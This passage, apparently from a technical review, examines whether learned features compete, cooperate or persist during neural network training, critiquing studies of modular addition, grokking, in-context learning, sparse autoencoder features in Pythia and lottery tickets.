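The simplest growth law comes from a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix and the result by another. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed in 2013 that learning in such a network splits into modes, separate patterns that link inputs to outputs. A mode's strength s is the product of one weight from each layer, so it follows the same S-shaped curve as the earlier example of a feature built from two weights. If the two weights are equal and the data set a target strength σ, the growth law is

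ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

Suppose modes A and B both have a target of 1, but A starts twice as strong:

| Time | Strength of A | Strength of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.527 | 0.355 | 0.172 |
| 4 | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.016 |

The gap grows to 17 times its initial size and then closes. This is a race rather than competition, because B's numbers would be the same without A.

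The result changes if A and B contribute to the same output and share one target. Each mode then grows at the rate 2s(σ − s_A − s_B), where the term in parentheses is the remaining error. A stays twice as strong as B, and growth stops at 0.667 for A and 0.333 for B. Without A, B would have reached 1. The two modes compete because each reduces the error that drives the other's growth, although neither makes copies of itself.

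A network can also learn features one after another without any of them displacing the others. Under the growth law, a mode that starts at 0.01 reaches half its target at time 1.3 if the target is 2, and at time 2.3 if the target is 1. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) found a similar order in a nonlinear network trained on addition, with numbers encoded as a sum of three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the strongest wave first.

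### Fourier frequencies as species

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), Ding, Guo and colleagues made the first detailed study of competition among features. They trained networks on modular addition with 59 numbers, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 40 + 30 is 11. The network turns each number into a vector called its embedding, and two hidden layers of 100 neurons combine the two numbers' embeddings.

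A network can solve this task by arranging the numbers in a circle and adding angles. There are 29 ways to do so with 59 numbers, one for each frequency k from 1 to 29. Frequency k places the number t at the angle 2πkt/59, so frequency 1 puts the numbers in order and frequency 2 goes round twice. A random embedding contains a faint trace of every circle. Ding and colleagues measured each trace as

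signal of frequency k = ‖Σₙ e^(−2πikn/59) Eₙ‖²

where Eₙ is the embedding of the number n. The signal is large when the embeddings form a clear circle at that frequency. After training, only three to five frequencies usually had a large signal, and the others had fallen almost to zero.

Ding and colleagues compared the frequencies with species that live on limited resources. To find out which frequencies would survive, they took ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the division of the data. A frequency's initial signal had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of runs in which it survived. They also changed the initial signal of one frequency. The frequency survived nearly every time when they made its signal much stronger than the average of the rest, and rarely when they made it much weaker.

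This experiment shows that a frequency's initial signal affects its own survival. To demonstrate competition, the researchers would have needed to strengthen one frequency and show that a different one became less likely to survive. In another experiment that comes close, they gave one frequency a strong signal, gave a second a fraction r of it, and set the rest near zero. The strongest always survived, and the second survived more often as r rose. But they varied the second frequency's own signal rather than its rival's, so this experiment does not demonstrate competition either.

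How quickly a signal changed in the first few steps also helped predict survival. Most signals shrank, but those of the eventual survivors tended to shrink less. A classifier that used both the initial signal and this early change identified survivors and non-survivors with 83.8 percent accuracy. But if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that every frequency will die would be 83 to 90 percent accurate. Ding and colleagues don't say whether they balanced the two groups, so the classifier's accuracy adds little evidence beyond the correlation.

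### Embedding size and weight decay as resources

More frequencies survived in larger embeddings, which Ding and colleagues interpret as more resources supporting more species. In a related experiment, they froze the random embeddings and trained only the later layers. Test loss was much lower when the embedding had more dimensions (d) than there were numbers to represent (p). They explain that reading a perfect circle out of a random embedding means solving 2p equations with 2d unknowns, which is generally possible only if d is at least p.

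When the embedding is trainable, however, its size also changes the starting conditions. Its entries begin with the same average spread at every size, so the expected initial signal is p × d. Going from 16 to 128 dimensions makes this signal eight times larger for every frequency. More frequencies might therefore survive simply because they all start stronger.

The number of survivors also depended on weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Without it, all the frequencies survived and the network failed on new sums. As the researchers increased it, fewer survived. They describe weight decay as the environment's limit on resources, but it isn't much like a shared supply, because how much it shrinks one frequency doesn't depend on how large the others are.

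### Why the equation is not ecological

To describe interactions among the frequencies, Ding and colleagues started with the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard ecological model. For prey x and predators y, these are

- dx/dt = αx − βxy
- dy/dt = δxy − γy

The products xy represent encounters between the two species. An extended version with products for every pair of frequencies fitted the data closely, but it had too many adjustable numbers. With 29 frequencies, there are 435 possible products, including squares. When the researchers used the fitted equation to calculate a whole training run, small errors accumulated and the result became unstable. They therefore dropped the products and used

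dxᵢ/dt = αᵢ₁x₁ + αᵢ₂x₂ + … + bᵢ

where xᵢ is the signal of frequency i, and the coefficients α and the constant b come from the fit. This linear equation reproduced the curves well, even when a sparse fitting method set most of the coefficients to zero.

Without the products, the linear equation lets a frequency grow from zero, whereas in the Lotka–Volterra and replicator equations a species that starts at zero stays at zero. If dx₁/dt = 1 − 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂, for example, a frequency with x₁ = 0 grows at a rate of 0.8 when x₂ = 1. When x₂ = 10, its rate is −1, which would make the signal negative, but the signal is a squared length and can't be negative. The equation can therefore describe the curves it was fitted to, but it isn't a general law for frequencies.

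In this respect, the networks behaved more like the linear equation than like an ecosystem. Frequencies that started near zero sometimes grew and survived. In one run, the researchers removed every frequency but one from the initial embedding, and the trained network still formed four circles, three of them at frequencies that had been removed.

Ding and colleagues interpret some pairs of frequencies as competitive and others as collaborative. But a negative coefficient for frequency j in the equation for frequency i may only mean that i shrank while j was strong. The fit covers the first 1,000 steps, when many of the signals were falling smoothly. Such curves are easy to express as combinations of one another, so different sets of coefficients could fit almost equally well. A stronger test would be to change the initial signal of j in a new run and check whether the equation predicts what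 happens to i.

### Frequencies that need each other

The frequencies also work together. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from a trained network, the network could not do the task. With two circles, its loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain why one frequency is not enough. In the network they analyse, a neuron with frequency k contributes to the right answer for x + y in proportion to

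cos²(πk(x − y)/p)

For p = 23 and two numbers that differ by 11, this factor is 0.005 at frequency 1 and 0.98 at frequency 2, so frequency 1 is almost useless for those sums but frequency 2 works well for them. Different frequencies also produce different errors, which cancel when the network adds their contributions. He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons with various sets of frequencies and found a loss of 1.64 with one frequency and almost exactly zero with all 11.

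The number three has no special importance, though. Ding and colleagues took the two frequencies that ended up strongest in a normal run, removed all the others from the initial embedding, and trained the network again. It solved the task with only those two, and its test loss fell faster than in the normal run.

This experiment comes closest of theirs to removing rivals. Competition would predict the faster learning, but the network could also have learned faster because the researchers had done part of its work by choosing the frequencies in advance. They measured the test loss, not how fast the two frequencies grew. When they kept two randomly chosen frequencies instead, the network had trouble learning and ended up with at least three circles, so removing rivals was not enough to make every pair of frequencies succeed.

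### A race inside each neuron

He and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a frequency wins. Their main experiments used 23 numbers, 11 possible frequencies and 512 neurons. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies and ends with one. For every frequency in a neuron, let α be its strength in the incoming weights and β its strength in the outgoing weights. While the weights are small,

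- dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D
- dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

D measures the misalignment between the incoming and outgoing waves. As D shrinks during training, each frequency grows faster. The frequency with the best combination of initial strength and alignment outgrows the others. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

A stronger frequency's lead widens faster here than in the linear network. If the waves are aligned and α is √2 times β, the second equation becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ², so doubling a frequency's strength quadruples its growth rate. For p = 23, two frequencies that start at β = 0.0012 and 0.0010 reach about 0.0195 and 0.0046 by time 17. The ratio of their strengths grows from 1.2 to more than 4.

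He et al. say that the frequencies compete, but they also describe the dynamics as fully decoupled, so this is again a race in which the frequencies don't interact. Neither of the two equations for a frequency includes the strength of any other, so removing the leading frequency at this stage would not make the runner-up grow faster.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive similar equations and add weight decay. Each frequency in a neuron has three strengths, one for each of the two input numbers and one for the output. If all three equal a and the waves are aligned, their equations reduce to

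da/dt ≈ Ca² − λa

where C depends on the data and λ is the weight decay. The frequency grows only if a starts above λ/C. With C at 1 and λ at 0.1, a frequency that starts at 0.12 grows and one that starts at 0.08 dies out, whatever the other frequencies do. In their experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew were each dominated by one frequency.

This threshold could explain the main patterns that Ding and colleagues found, even if no frequency harms another. Only a few frequencies would survive, stronger ones would survive more often, and raising the weight decay would leave fewer survivors. But the equations hold only while the weights are small, so frequencies might still compete later in training.

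A frequency that loses in one neuron can still survive in another. In the experiments by He and colleagues, different neurons ended up with different frequencies, and all 11 survived in the network. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) likewise found the survivors spread evenly over all the frequencies in a generalised version of the task. Ding and colleagues may have seen so many extinctions because all the neurons in their networks read the same embedding, whereas each neuron in the other studies has its own weights for the input numbers. The studies differ in other ways, including the number of layers, so this explanation is untested.

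A neuron doesn't have to settle on one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proves this for a network with a single ReLU neuron and no weight decay. In one case, the neuron initially responds to just one pair of numbers, then training switches it off and its weights freeze with every frequency equally strong. An appendix, first drafted by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, describes another case in which the neuron stays active but still doesn't settle on one frequency. Both cases have a positive probability under ordinary random starting weights, but the proofs don't establish how large it is. The result limits how general the race is, but it doesn't contradict what happens in wide networks, because a single neuron can't learn the whole task.

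### When features begin to affect each other

Neurons cannot keep learning independently, because they all contribute to one prediction and reduce the same error. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) divides training into three stages. First, the output layer fits the training data using the hidden layer's random features. Each hidden neuron then learns a feature independently. Finally, the neurons interact, so that those that respond alike push each other apart and the gradient turns towards features that are still missing.

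The second effect arises because a learned feature removes most of the error it corrects, leaving little to drive the growth of a duplicate. Features that would correct other parts of the error can still grow, so on this account competition is mainly between features that correct the same part.

In *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, Xu (2026) tested Tian's theorem on the repulsion between similar neurons. The theorem concerns a matrix calculated from the overlaps between the neurons' activations. For two similar neurons, it predicts a negative entry in the inverse of this matrix, which should push them apart. Xu checked the 200 most similar pairs in each of five networks. The signs matched the prediction in 86.5 percent of cases after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and in 98.5 percent after 300.

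The rule follows from matrix algebra, so this agreement is not evidence that the neurons affected each other. For two neurons with activations of length 1 and overlap c, the matrix has rows (1 + η, c) and (c, 1 + η), where η is the weight decay. The off-diagonal entry of its inverse is −c/((1 + η)² − c²), which always has the opposite sign to c. With more neurons, the similarity Xu calculates for a pair equals −η² times the corresponding entry of the inverse. The signs would agree for any activations, even random ones, so the mismatches must come from errors in the calculation.

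A more informative measurement by Xu is the typical similarity among the 200 most similar pairs, which rose from 0.20 to 0.64 over the same period. Xu selected the pairs afresh at each checkpoint, so they may have changed, but the network was clearly producing more near-duplicates. If similar neurons did repel each other, the effect was too weak to prevent this.

### Memorising and generalising circuits

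The idea of competition between whole circuits is best known from grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on new examples. Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network that groks contains a memorising circuit, which forms quickly, and a generalising circuit, which forms slowly but is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally strong predictions with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore favours the generalising circuit.

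The growth law shows how this would work. Let the strength of each circuit be s = e·a·b, where e is its efficiency and a and b are equal weights. Both circuits reduce the same error R, which is the target minus their combined strength. Adding weight decay λ gives

ds/dt = 2s(eR − λ)

Take a target of 1, λ = 0.1, and efficiencies of 1 for the memorising circuit and 2 for the generalising one. Suppose the generalising circuit starts out much weaker:

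1. The memorising circuit grows until R = 0.1, where its growth stops.
2. With R near 1, the generalising circuit's strength s grew at the rate 3.8s. With R at 0.1, it grows at only 0.2s, so the memorising circuit has slowed it nineteenfold.
3. The generalising circuit continues to grow, because at its efficiency it can do so until R = 0.05.
4. As R falls below 0.1, the memorising circuit loses more to weight decay than it gains, and it dies out.

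This is competition in the strict sense, and the equation has the Lotka–Volterra form, with terms that multiply the two circuits' strengths. Removing the memorising circuit at the end of the first step would let the generalising circuit grow at nearly its original rate. Without weight decay, both circuits would stop growing as R approached zero, and the memorising circuit would remain. The equation describes two circuits that are present at once, whereas the free-energy formula compares states of the whole network.

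Varma and colleagues took networks that already generalised and continued training them on much smaller sets of examples. The networks went back to memorising. This supports the efficiency account, because a circuit that memorises only a few examples can be more efficient than one that learns a general rule. But the researchers changed the data rather than removing either circuit, so the result doesn't show that one was suppressing the other.

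Weight decay had comparable effects in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, who gave a tenth of the training sums random answers. A network can learn those answers only by memorising them:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | The network learns every training answer, including the random ones, and fails on new sums |
| 0.0001 | It learns nearly every training answer and also solves new sums |
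| 0.0005 | It solves new sums but forgets the random answers |
| 0.001 | Training does not converge |

At the second setting, memorised answers and the general rule coexist. That makes sense if the general rule can't correct the errors on the random sums, which leaves them for memorisation to reduce. At the third setting, weight decay alone could explain why the random answers disappear. The simplified model above assumes that the two circuits are perfect substitutes, which they were not in these networks.

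Memorisation may even help generalisation to begin. According to Tian, the hidden layer receives a useful gradient only after the output layer has fit the training data. Tian also found that starting the output weights at zero, which removes random noise from that gradient, sped up feature learning by up to tenfold in some networks. Part of the delay in grokking may therefore come from noise rather than from suppression by a competing circuit.

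He et al. describe another apparent case of suppression during grokking. Their networks first mastered sums that occurred in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, while accuracy on training sums that occurred in only one order fell to zero. That accuracy had started at only about 5 percent, close to the 1 in 23 expected from guessing. The network lost some lucky guesses, so the fall is weak evidence that one learned ability displaced another.

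### In-context learning that fades

Some learned strategies weaken while the network keeps improving. In-context learning means working out an answer from examples in the prompt, whereas in-weights learning relies on associations stored in the weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies transformers trained to label images after a series of labelled examples, a task that either strategy could solve. In-context learning appeared first, then faded as in-weights learning replaced it, while the training loss continued to fall. Penalising large weights made in-context learning last longer. The paper suggests that the two strategies' circuits compete, but its main evidence is that one strategy weakened as the other strengthened.

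A later study by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the strategy that eventually replaced in-context learning had also helped it to form. This strategy was a hybrid that used stored associations between images and labels but also depended on the prompt. It shared parts of its circuit with in-context learning, which could emerge quickly only while the hybrid was also developing.

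This finding complicates the removal test because the result may depend on timing. Removing a rival early in training might harm the strategy it later displaces, while removing it late might allow that strategy to last. An experiment at one checkpoint could therefore suggest only cooperation or only competition. Singh and colleagues also built a small mathematical model that reproduced both effects, and used it to find a training set-up in which in-context learning persisted. This successful prediction is better evidence for the model than a close fit to existing curves.

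Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, studied four strategies in transformers that continued random sequences of symbols. Each strategy either retrieves a process known from training or infers a new one from the prompt, using the frequencies of either single symbols or pairs. The strategy that best described the output changed with the length of training and of the prompt. Because all four strategies describe the same output, when one describes it better, another will usually describe it worse. The results show that one strategy replaced another as the best description, but not that the growth of one weakened the circuit behind another.

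### Removing a rival during training

Removal experiments on a finished network also can't show whether one component slowed another's growth during training. Ji and colleagues compared removing two components of Pythia-1B at once with removing each one separately. If, for example, removing either component alone raises the loss by 1 but removing both raises it by 5, each probably compensates when the other is missing. This comparison shows only how the two work together at one checkpoint.

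To test for competition, researchers would copy a checkpoint, suppress one feature in the copy, and continue training both versions on the same data. If the suspected competitor grew more in the copy than in the original, competition would be a good explanation. They would also need to suppress an unrelated feature of similar importance in a second copy, because suppressing any useful feature raises the loss and could make many others grow. The two similar grammar features that Ge and colleagues saw alternating in Pythia would be suitable candidates.

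| Study | One rises as another falls | Fitted interaction | A rival removed during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but only for the first 1,000 steps | Partly; they removed rivals at the start and did not measure how much the others grew |
| He and colleagues | Yes, inside each neuron | No; each frequency has separate equations | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No; each frequency has separate equations | No; they changed the weight decay |
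| Xu | No | No; the sign rule holds for any activations | No |
| Varma and colleagues | Yes | No | No; they changed the amount of data |
| Singh and colleagues (2023) | Yes | No | No; they changed the penalty on large weights |
| Singh and colleagues (2025) | Yes | Yes, in a small model that also guided a new experiment | Partly; in-context learning emerged more slowly without its rival |
| Park and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

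## Which features last, and why

A feature may outgrow its rivals early and still fade later, or last to the end of training without ever having had a rival, so persistence needs separate evidence. Features can undergo selection by survival alone, as quartz grains do, only if some property of theirs affects how long they last. The life-history study, a May 2026 preprint, is the fullest attempt to find such a property. It concludes that features that fire on many tokens early in training tend to last, that narrow ones mostly die, and that the model depends heavily on about 50 of the lasting ones.

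### Broad features and persistent carriers

The study compares four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, matching features between checkpoints by firing pattern. The researchers sorted the features born at step 1,000 into quarters by breadth, a measure of how widely a feature's activity is spread across tokens. In Pythia-160M, 43 percent of the broadest quarter survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6 percent of the narrowest. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38 and 0.4 percent. The researchers suggest that a broad feature receives gradients from more tokens and is less likely to stop firing when the text changes.

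The features were also arranged in a hierarchy. A link runs from a broad feature to a narrower one if enough of the tokens that activate the narrower feature also activate the broad one. A feature with ten or more others below it is a root, one with one to nine is a mid, and one with none is a leaf. A persistent carrier is a root whose lineage is present at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M has 51 persistent carriers and Pythia-410M has 49. One carrier in layer 8 of Pythia-160M fires on words that open a sentence, such as "Although", "Despite" and "However", and has 243 features below it.

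In the untrained Pythia-160M, the hierarchy included only 2 percent of active features. By step 1,000 it included 31 percent, and by the end of training 64 percent, or 1,535 of 2,408. The low starting figure shows that such nesting doesn't arise in just any set of activations. The researchers call the hierarchy a scaffold and describe the carriers as recruiting the features below them, but a link means only that two features fire on overlapping tokens. A feature for full stops in legal text would sit below a general feature for full stops even if the network computed the two independently.

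One of the study's safeguards against chance links also seems ineffective as written. If a broad feature fires on 5 percent of tokens, it should fire on about 5 percent of an unrelated feature's tokens by chance. The natural check would divide the observed overlap by 0.05 and require a result above 2, but the study's formula also divides by the fraction of tokens on which the narrower feature fires. If that fraction is 1 percent, unrelated features score about 100 instead of 1, so a cutoff of 2 excludes nothing. The study is protected against chance links mainly by another rule, which sets the required overlap so that at most ten should arise by accident.

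### Carriers have to be born early

Most carriers were present by step 1,000, and the study reports that this share rises when the definition becomes stricter. Converting its percentages for Pythia-160M back into counts shows why:

| Checkpoints required (of 6) | Carriers | Born by step 1,000 | Share born by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 4 | 51 | 37 | 73% |
| at least 5 | 43 | 37 | 86% |
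| all 6 | 37 | 37 | 100% |

The share of early carriers rises because a stricter rule removes only carriers that formed later, while the number of early carriers stays at 37 in every row. A feature present at all six checkpoints must, by definition, have been present at the first. The rising share is therefore not good evidence for the researchers' claim that early formation isn't a product of the threshold.

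Even under the loosest rule, a feature born after step 40,000 cannot be a carrier, however stable it is, because only three checkpoints remain. Most of the 51 carriers could have appeared at step 10,000 or 40,000 under this definition but did not, which is a real finding. To test whether early features are more durable, though, researchers would have to track features born at different times for the same number of steps. For example, they could compare the survival of features born at steps 1,000 and 40,000 after roughly 80,000 further steps.

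The checkpoint spacing also affects the claim that features appear, die and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1 percent of training than afterwards. The first transition covers 1,000 steps, while the other five average 28,400. If matching errors produced the same number of false events at every transition, the rate per step would look 28 times higher at the start even if nothing real had happened. But spacing doesn't explain all of the early burst. When the researchers weighted births by the number of tokens on which each new feature fires, so that broad features counted for more than narrow ones, 84 percent of the total in Pythia-160M fell in the first phase.

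### Lasting longer or matching more easily

Matching errors alone could produce the large gap in survival between broad features (43 percent) and narrow ones (0.6 percent). A feature that first appears at step 1,000 has to pass five matches to reach the end, so small differences in match rate compound. If every match succeeds at the same rate, 43 percent survival requires a match rate of about 84.5 percent (0.845⁵ ≈ 0.43), and 0.6 percent survival requires about 36 percent. If broad and narrow features matched at those rates in two dictionaries for the same checkpoint, the whole gap could appear in a network that never changed.

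The cutoff for counting a feature as alive, firing on 100 of the 20,000 sample tokens, also favours broad features. At the end of training in Pythia-410M, the median leaf fires on 0.9 percent of tokens, or 180, and the median root on 4.8 percent, or 960. The leaf would fall below the cutoff if it lost 45 percent of its tokens, while the root would have to lose 90 percent.

Evidence on whether broad features are easier to match is mixed. *Position* (2025), which urges interpretability researchers to prioritize consistent features, compared independently trained top-k dictionaries for Pythia-160M. Features that fired more often had closer counterparts in the other dictionaries. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three dictionaries with different seeds on one checkpoint of Pythia-70M and tried to predict which features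 would recur in all three and which would appear in only one. The effect looks weak in their results.

They scored each predictor by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen recurring feature ranks above a randomly chosen non-recurring one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Firing frequency alone scored 0.61, and 0.57 in Pythia-160M. A feature's contribution to reconstruction scored 0.80. The best single predictor, at 0.82, was how closely a feature's direction resembled those of its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Their six measures together scored 0.87, and leaving out frequency made no difference.

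On these figures, the effect of frequency seems too weak to produce match rates of 84.5 and 36 percent. But Lim and colleagues matched features by decoder direction, and their dictionaries were trained on up to a billion tokens. Of the features they could classify, 15 percent were stable after training on 50 million tokens, compared with 76 percent after a billion. The life-history dictionaries were trained on about a four-hundredth of those 50 million tokens, so their match rates for broad and narrow features could be very different. A same-checkpoint baseline for each breadth quartile would settle this.

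*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found the opposite pattern in pruning, the deletion of weights to make a model smaller. The researchers trained dictionaries on three language models before and after deleting up to 60 percent of their weights. After they deleted the smallest 30 percent of weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76.0 percent of the rarest fifth of features still had a close match, compared with 14.6 percent of the most frequent fifth. Rare features survived better in nearly all of the 17 conditions they tested. They propose that frequent features are more vulnerable because they rely on weights that many features share.

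Their baseline suggests a different explanation. Two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds shared only 1 to 4 percent of their features, while dictionaries for the original and the lightly pruned model often shared 50 to 80 percent. This is strange, because two dictionaries for the same model should overlap more than dictionaries for different models. Borobia and colleagues treat the difference as proof that they measured effects of pruning, but they used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons. If both dictionaries started from the same random directions, rare features might match simply because they receive few updates and had not moved far in either dictionary. Pruning also removes weights all at once, without further training, so the result is weak evidence about which features gradient descent preserves.

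### What removing the carriers costs

The life-history study's second main claim is that the model depends on its carriers far more than on other features. Removing features one at a time didn't reveal this, because removing a root, mid or leaf did about the same damage per firing. The researchers therefore removed all the carriers together, across all the layers studied, and report that the loss rose about 91 times as much as when they removed the same number of control features that did not persist.

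That ratio is much less certain than it looks, because the damage from removing the controls is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Suppose removing the carriers does 0.91 of damage and removing the controls does 0.01, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07. The ratio is 91, but it would be 13 if the true value for the controls were 0.07 and 910 if it were 0.001. The difference between the two would be more informative. In Pythia-160M, the intervals for carriers and controls overlap, so a difference is possible but poorly established.

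In Pythia-410M, removing narrow features harmed the model more than removing the non-persistent controls. Removing the controls was therefore unusually harmless, so a ratio that uses them exaggerates how special the carriers are. However, the gap between carriers and controls reappeared in every repetition with other seeds, which supports the claim.

The cost was also concentrated in an unexpected group. A language model labelled the 51 carriers of Pythia-160M from their strongest tokens, and the researchers divided them by how confident the labels were:

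| Carriers removed together | Number | Rise in loss (nats) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high confidence, such as word endings and connectives | 32 | 0.001 | −0.31 to 0.17 |
| Low confidence, mostly fragments of characters and separators | 19 | 0.91 | 0.06 to 2.55 |

A nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural, and a rise of 0.91 means the typical probability of the correct next token falls to about 40 percent of its former value. All 51 carriers together account for a rise of 1.00 nat. The readable ones alone account for almost no rise, while the group with the large effect includes a layer-2 feature whose eight strongest tokens are all the symbol that replaces undecodable text.

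The researchers anticipate the objection that they merely found features for handling the tokenizer's output. They reply that the readable carriers also meet every criterion for a carrier, so the scaffold exists without the other 19. This answers the objection to the scaffold's existence, but it does not show that the model depends on the scaffold. Removing the readable carriers alone does not measurably harm the model, and the harm from removing the 19 could be anywhere from slight to enormous.

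Very large activations might explain why such obscure features matter so much. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, which can make one direction account for most of the variation in a layer. If the 19 carriers fire at such positions, removing them could disturb the whole computation regardless of what they represent, but the life-history study doesn't test this.

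The matching procedure could also make lasting features look important by favoring important ones. In earlier work cited in the same paper on massive activations, features that recurred across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. A chain of matches would then retain important features because every dictionary finds them, even if unimportant ones lasted just as long in the network. Borobia and colleagues offer some evidence against this. They removed, one at a time, 100 features with the closest matches after pruning and 100 with the worst, and the average effects on predictions differed by at most 1.2 percent.

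A further experiment on Pythia-410M measured how much removing features disturbed the activations. Early broad features caused thousands of times more disturbance than features outside the hierarchy. But they caused 6.3, 0.41, 6.7 and 1.2 times as much as specialised features from the end of training in the four layers, so in one layer the late features had the larger effect. A large disturbance also doesn't necessarily affect predictions much. When Bernas and colleagues selected the few components that preserved a model's predictions, the activations rebuilt from them had an error equal to 96 percent of their variance.

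In layer 17 of Pythia-410M, removing the early broad features caused considerable disturbance even though none of them lasted long enough to become carriers. A feature can therefore have a large effect early in training and still disappear.

### Predicting which features will last

The researchers also tried to predict the carriers from firing patterns at step 1,000. Their classifier reached an AUC of 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M, so it ranked a future carrier above a non-carrier about four times in five. A feature's breadth contributed most to the prediction, followed by the number of features below it in the hierarchy.

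Because carriers are rare, even a good ranking puts mostly non-carriers at the top. Of the 3,198 features active at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, 37 became carriers. Only four of these were among the 37 features that the classifier ranked highest, a precision of 10.8 percent. That is nine times better than chance, but a researcher who wanted to find 17 of the 37 carriers would have to follow the 370 highest-ranked features. Another 14 carriers appeared after step 1,000, so the classifier could not have predicted them.

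Some of the classifier's success also follows from how a carrier is defined. A carrier must be a root at the top of a set of narrower features, and the classifier uses the number of narrower features at step 1,000. It therefore partly predicts that a feature at the top of the hierarchy will stay there. Predicting survival among features of equal breadth and rank would show whether anything else about them matters. To check generality, the researchers trained the classifier on three layers and tested it on the fourth, and its AUC stayed between 0.74 and 0.79.

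They infer from the early prediction that a feature's function settles before its direction. The carriers' firing patterns were about as stable after step 1,000 as they would ever be, while their decoder directions kept changing throughout training. Ge and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also saw directions drift while meanings held. However, the matching rule makes the contrast look stronger here because it tests only firing patterns. Lineages whose firing patterns changed a lot would have ended, leaving only those with stable patterns to measure.

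About a third of the early carriers (35 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Pythia-410M) were already weakly active at step 0, when the weights were random. The researchers conclude that early training both amplifies existing structure and builds new features.

### Winning tickets in the starting weights

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin had already proposed in 2019, in their lottery ticket hypothesis, that training picks out something already present in a random network. They trained a network, deleted many of its weights, reset the rest to their original random values and trained again. The smaller network could often match the full one. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its starting weights happened to suit the task.

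Later researchers found that resetting the weights to their values from slightly after the start of training often worked better, so some of a ticket's advantage seems to come from early training. Others found that deleting the right weights could make an untrained network useful. These results don't show what a ticket contains, because a list of surviving weights is as hard to interpret as the network itself.

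*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) studies networks small enough to answer that question. The task is to decide whether a logical formula, such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)", is true. A neuron that pushes the output toward "true" eventually has positive weights on all four inputs of a clause, while one that pushes against it has one positive weight and three negative ones. The paper calls these patterns codes and counts how many of a neuron's weights have the wrong sign.

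For example, a neuron with weights (0.5, 0.3, −0.1, 0.4) is one sign away from the all-positive code. Of the 16 possible sign patterns, five are within one sign of it, so even a random network contains many near-codes. The question is whether the ones in a winning ticket are special. To find out, Bebchuk and Shavit compared networks with the same number of first-layer weights:

| Network | First-layer weights | Test accuracy | Final codes within one sign at the start |
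|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, all weights | 256 | 0.707 | 61% |
| 32 neurons, random half of the weights | 256 | 0.736 | 55% |
| 32 neurons, winning ticket | 256 | 0.767 | 69% |
| 32 neurons, all weights | 512 | 0.771 | 59% |

The winning ticket nearly matched the full network with half its weights. Near-codes were at 37 percent of all positions in both the winning ticket and the random half, but the winning ticket had more of them at the positions where codes eventually formed.

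Some of that advantage comes from hindsight, because the researchers chose which weights to keep after training the full network, and weights that end up important are more likely to have started with the right sign. So they also tried to find tickets early in training, ranking positions by their distance from a code and their movement towards it. These rules recovered more of the final codes than rules based only on weights. But the resulting networks were barely more accurate than those made by keeping the largest weights, and in networks with 128 or more neurons all the rules did about equally well.

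Some patterns that started close to a code did not survive training, most often those on neurons with many other candidate codes. In one run, a clause's code moved during retraining from a neuron that would have carried four codes to a less crowded one. Bebchuk and Shavit interpret this as competition for space. As with the frequencies in arithmetic networks, the decisive experiment would be to remove the other candidates from a crowded neuron and see whether the pattern that was lost then survives.

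The same clause codes tended to reappear in the retrained network even when different neurons carried them, much as attention heads in Pythia swap roles while the algorithm stays the same. A pattern therefore lasts in a ticket because the network can rebuild it, though not necessarily in the same place. Bebchuk and Shavit present their networks as a model organism and don't expect to find these exact codes in larger networks.

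The life-history researchers suggest that their carriers may overlap with winning tickets. To test this, they could delete some of Pythia-160M's weights, reset the rest and retrain the model, then check whether the carriers' firing patterns return more reliably than those of equally broad features that did not persist.

### Lasting because it lowers the loss

Suppose some kinds of feature really do last longer. The most direct reason would be that they improve the model's predictions. Let a feature have strength s and usefulness c, and let weight decay pull it towards zero with strength λ. Training then minimises

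½c(1 − s)² + ½λs²

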